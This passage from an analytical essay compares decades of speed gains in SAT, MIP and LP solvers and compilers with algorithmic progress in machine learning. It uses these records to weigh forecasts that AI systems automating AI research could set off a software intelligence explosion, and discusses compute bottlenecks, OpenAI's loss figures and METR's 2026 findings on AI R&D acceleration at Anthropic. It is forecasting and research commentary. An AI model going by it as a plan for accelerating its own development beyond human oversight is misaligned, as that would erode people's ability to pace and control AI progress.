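| Stockfish | 55% | 23% (tests) | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| MIP since 2002, illustration | 15% | 7% (assumed) | 2.0 | – |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 11% | 7% (authors) | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Compilers, illustration | 1–4% | 7–8% (assumed) | 0.1–0.6 | – |
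| US economy | 1.4% | 5.2% (researchers) | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On these assumptions, compilers look more like the US economy than like solvers. Even at the top of the range for speed gains, the ratio would reach 1 only if effort on compilers grew by less than 4% a year.

Compiler developers also do much work unrelated to speed, such as supporting new languages and processors. This does not affect r if the share of their time spent on speed stays constant, because r depends on how fast effort grows, not on its level. If the share has fallen, effort on speed grew more slowly than total effort, and the true r is higher than the illustration suggests.

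### What cheap AI labor could add

AI agents have already improved SAT solvers by about as much as a year or two of ordinary progress, for roughly $11,000 to $15,000. The Jones equation can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a much larger and lasting increase in labor. The immediate effect depends on λ, and estimates of λ vary widely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, for research in general, 100 times as much effort over a year would be equivalent to making research about 30 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of 0.74. It adds that λ could be closer to 1 for AI researchers. When a field hires many more people, the newcomers may be less able than those already there, but additional copies of an AI system are as good as the first.

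*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a model in which large communities are less efficient because people have to keep up with each other. At each step, one randomly chosen researcher extends the latest result if they already know it, and otherwise catches up. A new result takes about 12 steps on average with 100 researchers, and about 125 with 10,000. The larger group takes 100 times as many steps in the same time, so it advances about ten times as fast, which makes λ about 0.5. AI agents that can read a new result in seconds might lose much less time catching up.

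With the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, 100 times the effort would speed up progress only sixfold at first. Progress would then slow down as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Suppose a MIP solver normally improves by 16% a year, effort suddenly rises 100-fold and then stays constant, and β and λ have the same values as for Stockfish:

| Year after the increase | Improvement in that year | Total speedup | Total at the ordinary rate |
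|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 36% | 11 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 19% | 33 | 4.4 |

In the first year, the solver would improve as much as it normally does in five. By the tenth year, it would be improving only slightly faster than before the increase, although the solver itself would be more than seven times as fast as it would have been without it. The exponents come from a chess engine and nobody has tested the equation on so large a jump, so the pattern is more credible than the exact numbers. A higher λ would make the initial gains larger, and further increases in effort would keep progress fast for longer.

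Cheap labor may also increase only part of the effort. In NVIDIA's project to evolve a SAT solver, most of the cost was compute for running tests, so free language models would have cut the total by only 13% to 18%. If agents propose 100 times as many changes, someone has to pay to test them or find a cheaper way to choose among them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around such limits, including better extrapolation from small experiments and research that needs no experiments. It also mentions that better software can reduce the computing that experiments need. This applies to solvers, because testing a solver means running it. If a solver becomes twice as fast, its developers can run the same tests in half the time, but they usually move on to harder instances, which uses up some of the time saved.

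Cheap labor could change which improvements are worth making. A company may not want to pay an expert for months to speed up 1% of instances. Green and colleagues' agents wrote specialized SAT solvers at an average cost of $37 each, and at that price many such improvements become worthwhile. The estimates of r come from a period when only people could do this work, so they probably understate gains of this kind. The gains would also be hard to see in a benchmark average, because most would go to users with unusual problems.

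## Whether solvers and compilers are good guides to machine learning

The solver estimates of r matter for AI forecasts because AI systems may take over AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the link in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI systems do all the research and the supply of computers stays fixed, each improvement in AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers to look for the next improvement, which is harder to find. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

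Their example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), while the number of researchers only doubles, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in this simple model becomes infinite after eight months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take:

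| r | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

Even with an r of 0.7, AI software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing down further.

### How forecasters use estimates from other fields

Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates:

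| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Chess | 0.8 |
| LP solvers | 1.1 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but the last of these estimates come from Erdil and colleagues. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson take the median improvement that Sherry and Thompson found on problems of size one billion, 28% a year, and divide it by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, 7% a year, which gives about 4. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate. The same division gives about 2 for problems of size one million and 0.9 for size 1,000. Most programmers never design a new algorithm, so growth in programming jobs may not match growth in algorithm research.

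Eth and Davidson give the solver estimates less weight than the one for image recognition. Dropping LP and SAT would leave the median of the five estimates from Erdil and colleagues at 1.4. Eth and Davidson's own adjustments have a larger effect. They think r could be up to twice as high counting improvements made after main training, and perhaps twice as high again for new abilities, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because past progress took place while computing power was growing.

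Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the same evidence and uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimates about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation. In its model, r falls as software approaches a limit, which it places between a million and 10 quadrillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated systems. The solver estimates therefore have little direct effect on these forecasts. The solver records are more useful as evidence of what happens to a field over several decades, which machine learning cannot yet provide.

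### Measured progress in machine learning

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation a newer method needs to train a model to the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that this computation fell 44-fold for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. That is an efficiency gain of 72% a year, almost the same as the 74% for LP solvers between 1988 and 2002.

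For language models, the standard figure was long that of Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, has since compared it with three studies from 2025, by Scher, by Ho and colleagues, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker:

| Study | Yearly gain | Range |
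|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher, 2025, best guess | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and few tests stay useful for long. Some studies pick a level of ability and track the smallest amount of training computation that reaches it. This method can be badly wrong when there are only a few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Repeated every month for a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or 244 million. Other studies fit a statistical model, but may assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Correcting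 that assumption could lower some estimates by as much as a factor of nine.

Epoch AI's best guess is that machine learning algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. A MIP solver that improves by 22% a year takes almost 12 years to become ten times faster. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, a doubling each year, is far above the solvers' usual rates.

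A tenfold gain every year would imply a gain of about a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, better data and gains that grow with scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the role of data the way researchers test solvers, by running old and new versions. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared their scores on a set of fairly easy tests. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, those are efficiency gains of 51%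 a year from data and 24% a year from models and methods.

The 24% is close to the 22% for MIP and 26% for SAT, though some of the agreement must be chance. Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2's, already used the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, so their figure leaves out the largest single change. They also point out that much research on models makes huge training runs possible. That benefit doesn't appear in a small run, just as the benefit of a solver that uses less memory doesn't appear on a small LP.

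The evidence for gains that grow with scale comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, they compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of this gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, while other changes added little.

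This is a long extrapolation, because none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations. Between the two measured points, 30 times as much computation made the Transformer's advantage about four times larger. If that pattern holds and the computation used in training runs grows fourfold a year, the advantage would grow by 78% a year without any new ideas. Research would then account for only a factor of 1.7 in a measured threefold gain, and the simple ratio of growth rates used to estimate r would fall by about half.

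### The drop in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, its models' log-perplexity, also called loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the figures and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researcher records the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities over a whole text. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

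Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two line segments to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The acceleration can't yet be called an algorithmic speedup, because OpenAI did not say how much computation each model used. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis. Loss can fall because of better methods, better data or larger training runs, so the acceleration resembles a solver's total speedup, including hardware. Toby Ord, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI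 acknowledges having little test data.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation and thinks any other should have to beat it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training for two years, and the model released around March 2026 combined two years of research. Similarly, the 1998 version of the MIP solver CPLEX was ten times faster because its developers implemented decades of unused theory. Averaging the two slow years with the nine fast months that followed gives a decline in loss of about 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of seven. If gw is right, the recent slope is a poor guide to how fast loss will fall once the backlog is gone.

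### What the fields have in common

Solver developers and AI researchers both propose a change, test it on a fixed set of problems and keep it if the average improves. In both fields, this method can overstate progress, because solver developers tune their programs to public instances and AI companies can train models to do well on public tests without making them equally good at real work.

Gains are also uneven in both fields. In a year of changes to HiGHS, each technique had only a small average effect, as did most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The large jumps are rare: dual simplex and the 1998 release for MIP, clause learning for SAT, and the Transformer for language models. A forecast based on a few years without a jump could therefore miss one, and a forecast based on a jump will be too optimistic.

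The closest parallel between solvers and machine learning is that some improvements help more at larger scale. A cut that makes search trees shallower saves the most time on the hardest MIPs, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. In both fields, measured progress can therefore continue for a while after researchers stop finding new ideas, as users move to larger problems.

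### Objection: solvers do a fixed task

A solver's answer is either correct or not, so better solvers mainly save time, while AI models also gain new abilities. Loss misses many of these abilities because it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

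The best reply is that solvers gained abilities too. Most of the benchmark instances in MIPLIB 2017 could not be solved by any solver from around 2001. A company that can now plan its deliveries with a solver, but could not in 2001, would probably not describe the difference as saved time.

AI researchers also convert new abilities into speed by estimating how much more training the old method would have needed to reach the same level. But as with instances that old solvers could not finish, the estimate depends on what one assumes about the failures, and for some abilities the old method might never succeed at any scale. So the objection weakens the comparison of yearly rates more than it weakens the analogy. The rates of tenfold a year for AI and 22% a year for MIP do not measure quite the same thing, because the MIP figure leaves out every instance that the old solvers failed to solve.

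### Objection: machine learning is younger and grew faster

LP solvers doubled in speed every year in their first measured decade and have since sped up by 12% a year. Language models may still be in the equivalent of that first decade. The number of researchers publishing on LP and SAT grew by 7% to 8% a year, while AI companies have expanded far more quickly.

Suppose a leading AI company expands its staff 2.3-fold and its research computing 3.7-fold each year, and that computing counts for two thirds of its effort. Effort then grows about 3.2-fold a year. If training efficiency triples each year, the simple ratio for r is just under 1, compared with 1.5 for LP since 2001. By this measure, LP research achieved more for each doubling of effort, although AI progressed about ten times as fast. If training efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the ratio would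 be 2.

Because r compares two growth rates, rapid growth is not a problem in itself. It can even make r easier to estimate, since estimates are weakest where effort and speed both grew slowly and smoothly. The company's figures also leave out universities and rival firms, whose ideas it can use. If total effort in the field grew more slowly than the company did, the true r is higher.

The objection that machine learning is a young field is harder to answer. For the chess engine Stockfish, the simple ratio was almost three times the fitted r, because the early gains had been easier. Data on language models cover only a few years, and most studies assume that progress was constant over that time. Progress in LP solvers slowed, and progress in AI may too, though we can't use the timing of the solvers' slowdown to predict when.

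### Objection: data drive much of the progress

Solvers don't need training data, so their history has no equivalent to the gains machine learning gets from better text. In Patel and Han's experiment, data contributed more than three times as much as methods. Machine learning also gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But the larger model has to exist first, so distillation does much less to extend what AI can do.

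Data work may suit automation particularly well. Patel and Han relate Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. NVIDIA's agents worked on SAT solvers in much the same way.

It is unclear how far this can go, and the solver records can't be used to find out. The internet has a limited amount of text to filter, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI models can add to it without making the models worse. They also suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

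### Objection: AI experiments need far more computing

Testing for NVIDIA's project to improve SAT solvers cost an estimated $9,000 to $13,500, and a new solver is ready to use as soon as it compiles. Training a leading AI model, however, can occupy large data centers for months. If AI systems supply almost unlimited research labor, computing power may become the bottleneck for machine learning.

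Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing for 100 experiments a week. If it adds 9,900 AI researchers, each researcher can run only one experiment every 100 weeks. They can plan the experiments better and learn more from the results, so the company will still progress faster. How much faster depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists often describe this with a formula in which each input partly limits the other:

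research = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labor and C is computing, both equal to 1 at the start. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The exact limit with equal weights is 2⁵, or 32. A gentler alternative, the Cobb-Douglas formula, multiplies powers of the two inputs and has no upper limit. With a weight of two thirds on computing, it gives L^(1/3) when computing is fixed:

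| Labor multiplied by | Speedup with ρ = −0.2 | Speedup with Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 24 | 100 |
| no limit | 32 | no limit |

The two formulas are hard to tell apart for increases in labor of up to a thousandfold, so today's data can hardly show which is right. Under Cobb-Douglas with these weights, holding computing fixed also cuts r to a third of its value. The r of 3.5 for SAT solvers would fall to 1.2, just enough for acceleration, and the r of 1.1 for linear programming would fall to 0.4.

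Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of a ρ-type formula to data on four AI companies and got opposite answers about whether labor can replace computing. When the input was total research computing, labor could replace it fairly easily. The other version accounted for the growing size of the best models by counting how many near-full-size experiments a company could run, and there labor and computing strongly limited each other. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute well enough for large ones.

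The evidence is mixed. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In a survey cited by Forethought, AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing would slow their progress by 40%, while both formulas above predict a slowdown of more than 70%. If the researchers are right, computing is a weaker bottleneck than either formula implies, but people may underestimate how much they depend on something they have always had.

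Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, so the same computers can do more of both over time. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a company can make its next training run three times shorter and still use the remaining tenfold gain for a more capable model. They expect long training runs to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. This seems reasonable if the efficiency gains don't depend on scale. If they do, a company that couldn't add computing power would lose part of its usual progress, however good its researchers were.

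### Early evidence from Anthropic

Some direct evidence appeared in late 2026, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

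Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's training compute did not grow any faster during this period. That counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labor hardly helps. But a twofold speedup is too small to rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson still thinks much progress may depend on growing scale.

The doubling may have another cause. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, long before AI could do much research. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025. The two companies may have had the same one-time acceleration at different dates. Solver comparisons have this problem too. Much of COPT's rapid rise since 2021 came from catching up with other solvers, so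 it does not show the pace of the whole field.

Experiments could separate these explanations better than further analysis of past trends. Epoch AI suggests repeating the scaling comparisons with much larger training runs, measuring the gains from later stages of training, and observing how progress changes when researchers are short of computing. Companies could make the last a fair test by assigning computing budgets to teams at random. Solver developers could run a similar experiment much more cheaply by giving some teams a tenth of the usual test machines for a year. The result would apply only loosely to AI, but nobody has such data for any kind of software.

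### Which record fits which part of AI work

AI development consists of several kinds of work, and no single record fits all of them. The matches below are a judgment based on how the work is done, and no study has tested them:

| Part of AI work | Closest record | Main reason | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs models | Compilers | must keep the same calculation | can accept small errors |
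| Training methods | MIP solvers | many techniques that interact, gains that grow with scale | far more expensive tests |
| Fitting models to new chips | LP on graphics processors | the best method depends on the hardware | larger teams and budgets |
| Learning from checkable tasks | SAT solvers and chess engines | automatic scoring | has to carry over to other tasks |
| Training data | none | – | – |

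The compiler record is a good guide to the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. Engineers who speed up this code without changing the results are doing much the same job as compiler developers, and most of their gains are constant factors. The record is a weaker guide to the total cost of running a model. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the number of words per dollar, at equal quality, doubled about every 3.6 months from November 2021. That is about tenfold a year, compared with 1% to 4% a year for compilers. Lower hardware costs and profit margins contributed, but a company can also replace its model with a smaller one that is just as good, or store the model's numbers with fewer digits. A compiler can't replace the program, and it can change the rounding only in its riskier settings.

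MIP is the best match for training methods. Developers in both fields combine dozens of techniques whose effects overlap, so the gain from each is hard to isolate. In both, a backlog of old ideas occasionally produces a jump. Patel and Han's figure of 24% a year for better models and methods is also close to the MIP rate, at least at small scale. MIP is a weaker match for research that depends on very large runs, because solver developers can usually test an idea overnight.

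The Transformer succeeded partly because graphics processors can process all the words of a text at once during training. PDHG likewise became a leading LP method only when such hardware was available. In these cases, the question of how much of the gain is algorithmic may have no single answer, because the new method would have been a poor choice on the old machines.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming resembles work on SAT solvers and chess engines in that a computer can score every attempt. This makes progress easy to measure and automate. But a SAT solver only has to solve formulas, while an AI company hopes that a model trained on checkable problems will also get better at work that a computer can't score.
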